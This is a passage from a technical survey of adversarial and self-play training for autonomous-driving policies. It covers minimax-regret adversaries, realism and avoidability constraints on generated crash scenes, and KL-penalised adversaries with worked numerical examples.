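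Two further tests changed the car itself. One limited how fast the steering could turn, to imitate a real test vehicle, and the other varied the positions of the axles. Most of the adversarially trained policies did no better than the baseline, and many were less safe. Only the combination of fictitious self-play and the mixed reward improved safety, though it slightly reduced the driving reward.

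Ma and colleagues give three reasons for the poor zero-sum results. Some egos became too cautious. Others failed so often early in training that they settled permanently into poor driving. The adversary also became predictable, because the largest disturbance was nearly always its best choice. The ego therefore learned to counter that one disturbance and coped badly with others.

The last problem may be milder in traffic, because a hostile car gains nothing from going faster if it then misses the ego vehicle, whereas a stronger push on the steering nearly always does more harm. Traffic also needs a different measure of restraint, since a manoeuvre's strength can't be reduced to a single number. ADV-0 penalises paths that are unlikely in recorded traffic.

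### Regret and impossible scenes

A zero-sum adversary earns just as much from a crash that nobody could have prevented as from a crash caused by bad driving. Regret removes the reward for unpreventable crashes. It is the gap between the best return that any policy could achieve in a given traffic situation and the return that the ego actually achieves. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

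$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\psi\in\Psi}\Big[\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\mathcal{P}_\psi)-J(\pi,\mathcal{P}_\psi)\Big]$$

The two-car game from the previous section shows the difference. Suppose the other car can also ram the ego, which gives the ego a return of −20 whatever the ego does. The table shows the ego's return, with its regret in brackets.

| | Other car holds its lane | Other car cuts in | Other car rams the ego |
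|---|---|---|---|
| Ego keeps its speed | 10 (0) | −20 (24) | −20 (0) |
| Ego brakes early | 2 (8) | 4 (0) | −20 (0) |

With ramming allowed, every ego policy has a worst-case return of −20, so good and bad drivers score the same under the max-min objective. Ramming causes no regret, because the ego could not have done better with any other action. A regret-seeking adversary gains nothing from ramming and uses its other two actions. If the ego keeps its speed with probability $p$, its expected regret is $8(1-p)$ when the other car holds its lane and $24p$ when it cuts in. These are equal at $p=1/4$, so the minimax-regret ego keeps its speed in a quarter of encounters, compared with one in sixteen under the original max-min game without ramming. It brakes less often because regret also counts the reward lost by braking for a car that would have stayed in its lane.

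Nobody knows the best achievable return, but Dennis, Jaques and colleagues proposed a way to estimate it in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks. An adversary designs an environment, and two agents called the protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the task in it. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. The antagonist is rewarded for doing well, so it and the adversary work together to find environments that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot.

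The adversary gets no reward when neither agent can solve an environment or when both solve it easily, because their returns are then about equal. In the experiments, the adversary placed walls in grid mazes. A purely zero-sum adversary could wall off the goal, whereas PAIRED produced solvable mazes that became more complex as the protagonist improved.

The same paper proves that the minimax-regret policy succeeds wherever success is possible, under two assumptions. The first is that every success returns more than every failure, by a gap larger than the spread of returns within either group. The second is that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret never exceeds the spread within a group. A policy that fails in a solvable environment has a regret at least as large as the gap, so the failing policy cannot be the minimax-regret policy.

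ADV-0's driving reward does not meet this condition. If we again leave out the speed bonus, a car that crashes after 60 metres earns 50 points, more than the 30 earned by a car that safely completes a 20-metre route. To apply the theorem, a designer would need a much larger crash penalty or a separate score for success.

PAIRED's regret estimate also depends on the antagonist's skill. If neither agent has learned to brake hard and steer at the same time, an avoidable crash looks unavoidable and the adversary gets no reward for creating it. An antagonist that merely drives faster can also create regret in scenes without any danger. ADV-0 uses the ego's return instead of regret and excludes unreasonable attacks by limiting the hostile car's path.

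### Traffic with its own goals

In self-play, the main alternative to adversarial training, one policy drives many or all of the cars in the scene. Each car has its own destination and is penalised for its own collisions, and none is rewarded for making the ego fail. Because a collision usually penalises both cars, they learn to avoid one another while competing for road space. As the policy improves, the traffic around each car also drives better.

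The best-known example is Gigaflow, a 2025 system. Its reported distance between collisions or departures from the road was more than 3 million simulated kilometres, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026). The figure comes from a self-play evaluation, so it measures how safely the policy drives among copies of itself. Gigaflow also did well among other drivers, colliding in 0.43 per cent of scenes with rule-based traffic in Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings.

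Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu, using a detailed map with 436 kilometres of lanes. Each training scene held 32 cars in a square 200 metres across. The researchers varied the drivers by giving each car random reward weights, so that some cars put avoiding collisions above almost everything else and others gave it little weight. Their better policy, a small Transformer network, trained on 57 years of simulated driving. It scored 29 on routes from the CARLA benchmark, where Gigaflow scored 93, and it collided in 2.2 per cent of the Waymax scenes.

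Many of the failures came from the reward. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the incoming lane and penalised cars for crossing it. Some cars learned to drive around the line through the oncoming lane, which explained about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations inspected. Most of the others arose because CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

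The cars often failed to follow priority at junctions, which a collision count would miss. In 63 constructed encounters between a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line, there were no crashes, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of them. Hiding the stop lines from the cars changed the outcome in only one encounter. The copies of the policy had learned to coordinate without using the priority rule that human drivers rely on. At crossings, the policy stopped for only 39 per cent of waiting pedestrians.

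Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, address this problem of private conventions. They first train a network to imitate a small sample of human driving, and then use it as an anchor during self-play:

$$\text{loss}=\text{loss}_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{human}}\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

The last term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It raises the loss when the policy chooses actions differently from the imitator in the situations the policy encounters. The rest of the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

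Anchoring the policy to just thirty minutes of human driving reduced the collisions it caused from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent of 10,000 held-out scenes with replayed human traffic. The crashes were also milder, with 2 per cent of at-fault crashes changing the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3 per cent without the anchor. However, the anchored policy left the road more often, in 1.4 per cent of scenes compared with 0.6 per cent. In the 200 hardest interactive scenes, anchored policies still caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 per cent.

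Replayed traffic cannot show how people would respond to the car. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from a driving team at Xiaomi, discusses a similar weakness in training one ego car among cars that don't learn. By default, its reinforcement-learning policy controls only the ego, while the other cars replay recordings or follow rules such as the Intelligent Driver Model. Adding self-play brought only a small benefit on the nuPlan benchmark. The team attributes this to the benchmark itself, which uses rule-based drivers for reactive traffic and gives no extra credit for natural interaction. The team uses self-play for real-world deployment.

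DriveZero lists a Gigaflow score for only one nuPlan setting, where its ego-only policy scored 94.25 and Gigaflow scored 93.80. Ego-only training can therefore match self-play on a test with familiar rule-based traffic. This benchmark does not measure whether policies trained by self-play drive better among people.

### What selfish traffic misses and hostile traffic distorts

Dangerous situations in self-play arise mostly by accident. Near the end of the Tartu training, 49 per cent of collisions involved a car whose weight on avoiding collisions was below 0.1, although such cars appear in only about a fifth of all pairs. Random weights therefore keep some reckless cars in the traffic. But these cars do not search for the ego's weaknesses, and they may never produce the particular swerve that the ego cannot handle.

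Copies of one policy can also hide each other's faults. The Tartu car behind the stop line can pull out safely as long as the car on the main road has learned to give way, but a human on the main road would probably keep going. An adversary controlling the main-road car could exploit the mistake of pulling out, since holding its speed doesn't reduce its reward.

Hostile traffic has the opposite bias. A strictly zero-sum driver never leaves a gap out of courtesy, so the ego cannot learn when to accept one. Merging into dense traffic depends on judging whether the driver behind will slow down, and an ego that has met only attackers may learn to expect that no driver will. The excessive caution that Ma and colleagues observed is consistent with this concern. ADV-0's policies did not become timid in ordinary recorded traffic. They completed 74 per cent of the route on average, compared with 69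 per cent for policies trained only on recordings. But recorded cars neither yield to the ego nor try to block it, so this result is only weak evidence of how well the policies negotiate with other drivers.

Policies adapt to the traffic they train in. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained egos against replayed human traffic. Those egos caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenes with such traffic, but in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent when they drove among copies of themselves. None of these studies has trained the same ego once in hostile traffic and once in selfish traffic and then compared the two among human drivers.

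Designers can also mix different kinds of background agents in one scene. *DriveZero*'s simulator combines replayed and rule-based cars with occasional emergency braking. It marks 3 per cent of the vehicles ahead of the ego as candidates. At every step, each candidate has a 5 per cent chance of braking to a stop, at up to 10 metres per second squared. This exposes the ego to a rare danger while most of the traffic stays ordinary. An adversary can find emergencies that the designer of such a script did not think of.

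## Which adversaries are allowed: physics, realism and avoidable crashes

An adversary that searches for emergencies also finds useless ones, involving impossible manoeuvres, unrealistic driving or unavoidable crashes. The feasible set Ψ is supposed to exclude these. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* defines Ψ as the adversary behaviours that "remain physically plausible", but that phrase could mean that the manoeuvre is executable (a real vehicle could perform it), that it is realistic (a human might drive that way), or that the crash is avoidable (the ego has some way to prevent it).

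A manoeuvre can pass any two of these tests and fail the other:

| Manoeuvre | Executable | Realistic | Avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car 40 metres ahead changes lanes on an ordinary-looking path, but its heading jumps by ten degrees in a tenth of a second | No | Yes | Yes |
| A car misses the ego, then reverses to try again | Yes | No | Yes |
| A parked car pulls out 8 metres ahead of an ego travelling at 15 metres per second, with traffic on both sides | Yes | Yes | No |

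A model of recorded traffic may rate the lane change as likely because the manoeuvre's overall shape is ordinary, but at 15 metres per second the jump in heading requires a sideways acceleration of 26 m/s², about three times what tyres can provide on a dry road. *FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) reports the reversing car among the failures of its own method. People do make mistakes like the parked car's, but the ego vehicle needs about 17 metres to stop even if it brakes hard.

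### What a vehicle can do

Most simulators and generators check motion with a kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two wheels on each axle into one. If $v$ is the speed, $\delta$ the steering angle and $L$ the distance between the axles, the heading changes at the rate $(v/L)\tan\delta$. A car in this model cannot slide sideways or turn on the spot.

The model has no tyres, so it also permits turns that would make a real car skid. Sideways acceleration equals speed times turn rate, and braking uses up some of the same grip:

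$$\sqrt{a_{\text{forward}}^2+a_{\text{sideways}}^2}\;\le\;\mu g$$

$\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The right-hand side is roughly 8 to 10 m/s² on dry asphalt and far lower on ice.

Many adversaries work with fixed limits instead. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) allows accelerations between −5 and 5 m/s² and turn rates of up to 1.5 radians per second. These limits are reasonable in a car park, but at 15 metres per second the highest turn rate would need 22.5 m/s² of sideways grip. The method therefore relies on its traffic prior to make such choices improbable.

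A hostile car also must not pass through other objects. Designers often penalize this instead of forbidding it. For example, Chen and colleagues' adversary loses 15 points for hitting another background vehicle.

### What a human might do

An attack can be physically possible and still look unrealistic. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (Hao, Cui et al., 2023) shows head-on, rear-to-rear and T-shaped collisions that arise when a generator ignores realism. Human drivers also collide head-on and at right angles, so the type of crash is a poor guide to realism. Realism depends on whether a person would have driven the path that led to the crash.

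Hao and colleagues measure this with a model of human driving. They train one network to imitate recorded drivers and a second to tell the imitations from the recordings, until the second network can no longer do so reliably. The adversary then earns reward for approaching and hitting the tested car, plus a bonus for choosing actions as the imitator would:

$$R_{\text{natural}}=\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{M-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{imitator}\,\|\,\text{adversary})}{M},\,0,\,1\right)$$

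The constant $M$ is roughly the divergence at the start of training, so the bonus is near zero for an untrained adversary and reaches 1 for one that drives exactly like the imitator.

Such a model learns mostly from uneventful driving. Hao and colleagues also dropped demonstrations that ended in a collision, so their imitation model had no examples of the mistakes that lead to crashes. A manoeuvre can have a low likelihood because it is unlike human driving or only because it is rare, and the adversary should produce rare mistakes. ADV-0 is designed to search among low-likelihood manoeuvres. Its attacks have lower and more varied likelihoods than CAT's but score about the same on a separate realism penalty.

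Other measures compare whole collections of scenes. Cui and colleagues compare the speeds and accelerations of hostile cars with those in the recordings, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. This check ignores the cars' positions, so a car driving on the wrong side of the road at a normal speed would pass. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' adversary crossed solid lines because its observations contained no map.

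A method that checks the realism of each step separately can miss an unrealistic path. For example, a car can cross two lanes through a series of slightly unusual steps, none of which is improbable enough to exclude. ADV-0 avoids this problem by scoring the whole path, but its objective has no term for whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash.

### The largest feasible region

To define a way out, let $h(s)$ be positive if the ego is in a collision in state $s$ and negative otherwise. Then let

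$$V_h^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t\ge 0}h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s$$

Taking the maximum over a drive scores it by its worst moment, so a single collision outweighs any number of safe moments. Taking the minimum over ego policies then gives the policy whose worst moment is least bad. If $V_h^*(s)\le 0$, some policy stays safe from $s$ onwards. The set of all such states is the ego's largest feasible region, which is different from the feasible set Ψ of adversary behaviours.

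Nobody can compute this region exactly for busy traffic, and watching one ego drive reveals only the states from which that ego stays safe. Chen and colleagues therefore estimated the region from 300,000 recorded interactions in the CARLA driving simulator. Two driving programs each supplied 100,000 in ordinary traffic, and one of them supplied the rest while facing an unrestricted adversary. The researchers set $h$ to −1 when every other vehicle was more than ten centimetres away and to 18 otherwise.

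They trained two networks on these data. $Q_h(s,a)$ estimates the worst moment that follows if the ego takes action $a$ and then drives as well as possible. Its training target is

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),V_h(s')\}$$

where $s'$ is the next state. $V_h(s)$ should equal the lowest $Q_h$ over all actions. To approximate this minimum, the researchers made an error nine times as costly when $V_h$ is above $Q_h$ as when it is below. $V_h$ therefore settles near the lowest values among the actions in the recordings.

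The estimate therefore includes only escapes that resemble recorded ones. If neither driving program ever braked and swerved at the same time, the estimate will probably classify a crash as unavoidable in a state where the ego must do both. Chen and colleagues also found that the region changed with the settings for $h$, and they attribute this to the limited data.

The definition also does not specify what the other driver does next. From the same state, a car may be able to escape a driver who holds course but not one who keeps chasing it. To handle this, FREA rechecks the region at every step and trains the adversary to respect it.

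### Attacks that leave a way out

FREA rewards its adversary for reaching a point on the ego's planned route, not for hitting the ego. While the ego is inside the estimated region, training reinforces actions that increase this reward. Once the ego leaves the region or is about to, training reinforces only actions that help the ego get back in.

Chen and colleagues tested the adversary at junctions in two simulated towns, against one of the driving programs that had supplied the data. An unrestricted adversary caused crashes in 37.5 and 30.0 per cent of runs. FREA caused them in 5.0 and 5.7 per cent, but produced more near misses than ordinary traffic. A simpler version, which only subtracted points when the ego left the region, caused crashes in 11.3 and 24.3 per cent. FREA's crash rate is low partly by design, because the adversary learns to back off even when the ego's own mistake created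 the danger.

SaFeR applies all three tests. Twice a second, it chooses one of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turn rate for the hostile car, and a bicycle model converts the choice into movement. A network trained on Waymo recordings ranks the combinations by probability, and SaFeR keeps the 20 most likely. It then picks the one that brings the hostile car closest to the ego without taking the ego out of the largest feasible region. If all 20 would take the ego out of that region, it picks the least harmful one.

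Cui and colleagues evaluated 1,000 Waymo scenes with and without the region check. With the check, 76.1 per cent of the scenes ended in a collision when the ego followed its recorded path without reacting. A planner that could react then drove the ego and solved 86.5 per cent. Without the check, collisions rose to 82.7 per cent, but the planner solved only 52.7 per cent.

The planner that measured solvability in the second stage had also supplied a third of the data for the region, so the region may reflect what that planner can do. One planner's failure also does not show that a crash was unavoidable. The planner solved only 32.4 per cent of the scenes from a rival generator, ADV-BMT, and Cui and colleagues conclude from this that most of its collisions were unavoidable, but a better planner might have solved more.

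### Solvable scenes that the ego fails

An attack that every ego survives teaches as little as one that no ego survives. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, aim for a band between the two, made up of scenes that some driver could solve but the current ego does not. They use one score for each condition. The feasibility score $\sigma$ is meant to be negative when no braking or steering could prevent a collision, and the risk score $\phi$ estimates how likely the ego is to crash soon. The adversary solves

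$$\max\;J_\phi\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_\sigma\ge\varepsilon$$

where $J_\phi$ and $J_\sigma$ are the expected discounted sums of the two scores, and $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin.

The score $\sigma$ comes from formulas rather than recorded driving. Ruan and colleagues start from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's rules for safe distances. They remove the allowance for reaction time and assume the hardest possible braking, which gives a car's shortest stopping distance. They compare this with the actual gap, lengthwise and sideways, and allow for how far the cars could move apart before contact. The remaining shortfalls lower $\sigma$ from its maximum of 1.

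Ruan and colleagues object that FREA's region depends on a particular controller. This is true of the learned estimate, which depends on the programs that supplied the data, but not of the region's definition, which considers every possible policy. Their own score avoids this problem but depends on assumed limits, including a maximum braking rate for the ego of 3.0 m/s², which is gentle for an emergency. At that rate, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 37.5 metres to stop, compared with 17.3 metres at 6.5 m/s². The score therefore rejects some scenes as unsolvable even though a car with good brakes on a dry road could avoid a crash.

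A constraint on the sum over an episode can be satisfied even if a crash is unavoidable at a few moments, because many safe moments offset them. ScenePilot therefore chooses its objective at each step, much as FREA does. Training favours feasibility when $\sigma$ is below the margin or about to fall below it, and risk otherwise. The margin cycles through eight levels from 0 to 0.35, so the adversary trains at different distances from the limit. In a sample of scenes, the collision rate was 37.6 per cent with margins below 0.1, 10.7 per cent with margins between 0.2 and 0.3, and zero at 0.35.

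Both constraints contributed to the adversary's collision rate. In scenes where a car runs a red light, the adversary caused collisions in 93 per cent of runs with both constraints, 75 per cent with only the feasibility constraint and 37 per cent with only the risk constraint. Across eight kinds of scene, the average was 89.3 per cent, compared with 83.1 per cent for ChatScene, which generates scenes from text descriptions.

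These rates depend as much on the egos as on the attacks. The three egos observed only four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, their speed, their turn rate and whether a vehicle was in front. They could hardly anticipate a car approaching from the side. In a separate test with left turns across traffic, ScenePilot caused collisions in 11 per cent of scenes against CARLA's autopilot and 16 per cent against TransFuser, a system that drives from camera and laser data. The band is therefore narrower for a more capable ego, and it has to be adjusted as training improves the ego. Ruan and colleagues also fine-tuned an ego on scenes from the band, which made it crash less often.

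### When the clock starts

Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, judge avoidability after the crash. In their method, a small language model writes scenes in which two hostile cars take up positions around the ego on a motorway-like road. A stronger model gives it new instructions when progress stalls. About 91 per cent of the scenes ended in a collision. A collision counts as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in its last two seconds, the ego had at least five metres of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than

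$$d_{\text{stop}}=\frac{v^2}{2\times 6.5}+1.5\ \text{metres}$$

The first term is the braking distance at 6.5 m/s², and the 1.5 metres are a safety margin.

Suppose a stopped car appears 12 metres ahead of the ego and there is no room to steer around it. At 15 metres per second, the ego needs 225/13 + 1.5 = 18.8 metres to stop, including a 1.5-metre margin, so it cannot avoid the crash. At 10 metres per second, it needs 100/13 + 1.5 = 9.2 metres and can stop in time. With the gentler braking that ScenePilot assumes, the ego would need 16.7 metres at the lower speed even without the margin, and both crashes would count as unavoidable.

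Whether the faster ego could have avoided the crash depends on how far back we consider its actions. By the time the stopped car appears, the ego can no longer avoid hitting it. But two seconds earlier, it could have slowed from 15 to 10 metres per second with moderate braking, and then stopped in time once the car appeared.

Whether a crash was avoidable becomes a trivial question if it is judged from too late or too early a moment. Every crash is unavoidable in its final instant, so Ruan and colleagues leave out the last 0.8 seconds when they count infeasible moments. The ego vehicle could also have avoided almost any crash by never setting off. A sensible starting point is the moment when a careful driver would first have reason to slow down, for example on seeing a row of parked vans that hides the pavement.

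Because *Teach-to-Crash* uses a two-second window, its rule labels some high-speed crashes unavoidable however long the obstacle was in view. An ego travelling steadily at 60 miles per hour covers 53.6 metres in two seconds but needs 56.8 metres to stop, so the rule always labels a crash into a stationary obstacle unavoidable if there is no room to steer around it. At 48 miles per hour the ego covers 42.9 metres and needs only 36.9 to stop, so the rule labels the same kind of crash avoidable if the obstacle was there throughout the window.

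When Ghazal and colleagues tested both speeds, the rule labelled 39.8 per cent of collisions avoidable at 60 miles per hour and 80.3 per cent at 48. This fits the idea that lower speed makes escape easier, but some of the difference may come from the fixed window. They also generated separate scenes for each speed. For PAFOT, an evolutionary search method, the avoidable share stayed at 31 per cent. The rule for side space is also generous, since it counts five free metres even if the ego vehicle has no time left to use them. Ghazal and colleagues describe their thresholds as heuristic.

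The point from which avoidability is judged also affects training. If the adversary must check at every step that the ego can still avoid a crash, it is not allowed to pull out 12 metres ahead of an ego travelling at 15 metres per second, but it is allowed to if the ego is travelling at 10. The faster ego therefore never learns that it was driving too fast past the parked vans. A check from the start of the episode would allow the attack at either speed, because the ego could have slowed down in time.

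The one relevant experiment shows no sign of this effect. Chen and colleagues trained one ego with FREA's adversary and another with ordinary traffic. The FREA-trained ego took 75 seconds per completed route in one town, compared with 68 for the other ego, and 56 compared with 57 in the second town. But the experiment was not designed to detect speeding near hidden hazards.

### Whether unavoidable crashes are worthless

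The usual argument for excluding unavoidable crashes is that the ego cannot learn from them. If every action leads to the same return, the policy gradient is zero on average, and the scene adds only noise to training. Such a scene also can't be used to tell a good ego from a bad one in testing, because both crash.

Whether all actions are equally good depends on what the reward measures. If the ego is travelling at 15 metres per second when it meets a stopped car 12 metres ahead, it crashes at full speed unless it brakes. With full braking it still crashes, but at $\sqrt{15^2-2\times6.5\times12}=8.3$ metres per second and with 31 per cent of the original kinetic energy, which makes a large difference to the people in both cars.

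ADV-0's reward does not account for impact speed. Both drives earn 12 points for distance and another 12 from the speed bonus, added up over steps of a tenth of a second. Both lose 10 for the collision, so without discounting each earns 14. If the penalty were instead proportional to the square of the impact speed, and set at 10 for a crash at 15 metres per second, the braking ego would lose only 3.1 points. It would then learn from the scene to brake even when it cannot stop in time.

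With such a penalty, the two drives would also differ in regret, but being hit from behind in a queue would still cause none. It is therefore better to exclude scenes in which the ego's choices cannot change the harm, since avoiding the crash is only one way to change it.

In a zero-sum game, a severity penalty also rewards the adversary for faster impacts. If nothing else limits the adversary, it may concentrate on high-speed head-on crashes. A designer could instead add a fixed share of scenes with unavoidable crashes to the training and restrict the adversary to scenes where a crash is avoidable.

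There is little evidence on collision severity. Chen and colleagues measured impact speed and force, and found that FREA's adversary produced the least severe collisions. But they compared different adversaries against the same ego vehicle, so the result does not show whether an ego can learn to make its collisions less severe.

### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

As the two-car game showed, a set Ψ that is too wide can make the ego timid or give good and bad driving the same score under the max-min objective. To test the effect on learning, Chen and colleagues used the same algorithm to train egos in ordinary traffic, against an unrestricted adversary, or against FREA's adversary. The table shows how often each ego crashed, averaged over ten runs.

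| Ego trained with | Town05, ordinary traffic | Town05, FREA | Town02, ordinary traffic | Town02, FREA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 11% | 39% | 39% | 79% |
| Unrestricted adversary | 17% | 36% | 40% | 79% |
| FREA's adversary | 3% | 31% | 40% | 73% |

Training against the unrestricted adversary barely helped the ego and made it worse in Town05's ordinary traffic. Training against FREA's adversary helped in three of the four tests. The gains against FREA were modest, even though this ego had trained on that type of attack. A better driver could probably have avoided many of these attacks, since the driving program from the earlier test crashed in only 5 to 6 per cent of its runs against FREA.

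An adversary can also be too strong for training even when it stays within the allowed set. When ADV-0 always chose the candidate path with the lowest estimated return, the ego vehicle performed worse after training than when the choice was partly random. The researchers suspect that the strongest attacks overwhelm the ego early in training. Choosing almost at random also gave poor results, because the attacks then rarely exposed a weakness.

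SaFeR shows how abruptly a set of allowed moves can become too narrow. When the hostile car could choose only from the 10 most likely moves at each step, it hit the non-reacting ego in 20.3 per cent of scenes. With 20 moves, it did so in 76.1 per cent. Raising the number to 100 added only about four percentage points but more than tripled the divergence between generated and recorded speeds, from 0.161 to 0.517. Cui and colleagues did not train an ego on these scenes, but one trained against a car limited to 10 moves would have met few dangers.

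A narrow set also weakens the guarantee, which covers only the behaviours in Ψ. If the recordings contain no driver who runs a red light at full speed, a strict realism test will exclude one. The ego may then reach a high worst-case return in training without learning to check for cross traffic before entering a junction on green.

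## Penalising unlikely traffic, and what the theorems guarantee

A hard limit treats every behaviour inside Ψ as equally acceptable. If Ψ contains a driver who runs red lights, the adversary can put one at every junction. The latest version of *ADV-0* (Nie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit with a penalty that grows as the adversary's choices depart from the traffic prior. The adversary may still choose any path to which the prior gives some probability.

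For one scene, let $p(Y)$ be the prior probability that the hostile car follows path $Y$, and $J(Y)$ the ego's expected return if it does. The adversary picks its own probabilities $q(Y)$ to minimise

$$\sum_Y q(Y)\,J(Y)\;+\;\tau\sum_Y q(Y)\log\frac{q(Y)}{p(Y)}$$

The left-hand sum is the ego's average return, and the right-hand sum is the KL divergence from the prior. The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how strongly the objective penalises unlikely behaviour.

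Nie and colleagues start with a slightly different aim. They try to make the ego's return fall below a safety threshold as often as possible while keeping $q$ within a fixed KL divergence δ of the prior. A threshold provides almost no learning signal, because a path that nearly causes a failure counts the same as a harmless one, so they use the return itself instead.

### The best response of a penalised adversary

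The probabilities $q(Y)$ must add up to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for that condition, setting the derivative with respect to each $q(Y)$ to zero gives

$$J(Y)+\tau\left(\log\frac{q(Y)}{p(Y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

So $\log\big(q(Y)/p(Y)\big)$ equals $-J(Y)/\tau$ plus a constant that is the same for every path. The constant follows from the condition on the sum, and the result is

$$q^*(Y)=\frac{p(Y)\,e^{-J(Y)/\tau}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_Y p(Y)\,e^{-J(Y)/\tau}$$

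This is a Gibbs distribution, with $J$ in place of the energy used in statistical physics. It is the only optimum because the adversary's objective equals $\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*)-\tau\log Z$, and the divergence is zero only when $q=q^*$.

The formula weighs a path's likelihood under the prior against how much the path reduces the ego's return. A path that is ten times less likely than another under the prior becomes equally likely under the adversary if it reduces the return by $\tau\ln 10$, or about 2.3τ, more than the other does. The prior still imposes one hard limit, because a path with zero prior probability stays at zero however much it would reduce the return.

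### The soft minimum

Putting $q^*$ back into the objective gives the lowest value that the adversary can reach:

$$-\tau\log\sum_Y p(Y)\,e^{-J(Y)/\tau}$$

This quantity is a soft minimum. It approaches the ordinary average as τ grows, and the worst return among the possible paths as τ shrinks to zero. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) makes the same connection for whole decision processes, treating the robust Bellman equation as a limiting case of a risk-sensitive one.

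The soft minimum with its sign reversed is the entropic risk measure, which gives large losses more weight than an average does. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) uses this identity to translate between risk-averse control and a worst case with a KL penalty. An ego that faces the penalised adversary therefore has the same goal as a risk-averse ego in ordinary traffic, provided the penalty is counted in its score. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) recommends the penalised form especially when the uncertainty set is not explicit, as is usual in traffic.

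### An example with three paths

Suppose the prior gives a neighbouring car three possible paths. It holds its lane with probability 0.90, and the ego earns 50. It drifts towards the ego with probability 0.09, and the ego slows down and earns 40. It cuts in with probability 0.01, and the ego crashes and earns 0. The table shows the adversary's best response at three temperatures.

| | Holds lane | Drifts | Cuts in | Ego's average return | Soft minimum |
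|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, no adversary | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 48.6 | – |
| τ = 100 | 0.886 | 0.098 | 0.016 | 48.2 | 48.4 |
| τ = 10 | 0.342 | 0.093 | 0.565 | 20.8 | 40.3 |
| τ = 1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |

Under the prior, cutting in is 90 times less likely than holding the lane. At τ = 10, it becomes equally likely if it makes the ego lose $10\ln 90=45$ points. The ego loses 50, so the adversary cuts in more often than it holds the lane. At τ = 100, the ego would have to lose 450 points, so the adversary stays close to the prior. At τ = 1, a loss of 4.5 points is enough, and the adversary nearly always cuts in.

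The soft minimum is higher than the ego's actual return. At τ = 10, the ego's return averages 20.8, and the adversary's penalty accounts for the other 19.5 points of the soft minimum.

At high temperatures, the soft minimum is roughly the average return minus the variance divided by 2τ. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) derives a similar variance penalty for a related formula that averages over the agent's actions. Here the variance is 32, and the approximation gives the correct value of 48.4 at τ = 100. At τ = 10 it gives 47.0, far above the true 40.3, because the variance does not capture a small chance of a very large loss.

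The example also shows why a risk-averse ego still needs an adversary for training. If 32 paths are drawn from the prior, which represents ordinary traffic, there is a 72 per cent chance that none contains a cut-in. The soft minimum estimated from such a batch is typically about 48.5, well above the true 40.3. The adversary produces cut-ins often enough for the ego to learn from them.

### How rarity enters the ego's decision

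The max-min solution of the two-car game did not depend on how often drivers cut in, but with a KL penalty this frequency matters. Suppose that 1 per cent of drivers cut in and that the ego commits to one action before the adversary responds. At τ = 10, the soft minimum is 8.3 for keeping speed and 2.0 for braking early, so the ego keeps its speed. At τ = 5, the soft minimum for keeping speed drops to 1.9, and the ego brakes. If only one driver in a million cut in, the soft minimum for keeping speed would still be 10.0 at τ = 5. The penalty removes one cause of excessive caution, but the designer has to find a suitable τ, and the ego's choice can change abruptly as τ changes.

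Fixing the penalty weight τ also differs from fixing a limit on the KL divergence. In the three-path scene, the adversary at τ = 10 has a divergence of 1.95 from the prior, and a limit of 1.95 would produce exactly the same adversary. But suppose the three returns in another scene are 50, 49 and 48. Under the same limit, the adversary would still diverge by the full 1.95, making the rarest path common to lower the expected return by less than two points. With τ fixed at 10, its divergence is below 0.001. A fixed weight therefore keeps the adversary close to the prior except in scenes where strange behaviour does real damage. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* describes risk-sensitive control as a softened robust problem whose Lagrange multiplier is set in advance.

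### What temperature did ADV-0 use?

ADV-0 applies the Gibbs formula to 32 candidate paths proposed by a generator, which starts as a copy of the traffic prior. The method selects one path with probability proportional to $e^{-\hat J/\tau}$, where $\hat J$ is an estimate of the ego's return. It also uses preference learning to move the generator towards the Gibbs distribution.

Nie and colleagues got the best results at a selection temperature (τ) of 0.1. Training produced worse egos when it always used the worst candidate (τ near zero) or chose almost at random (τ = 5.0, by their account).

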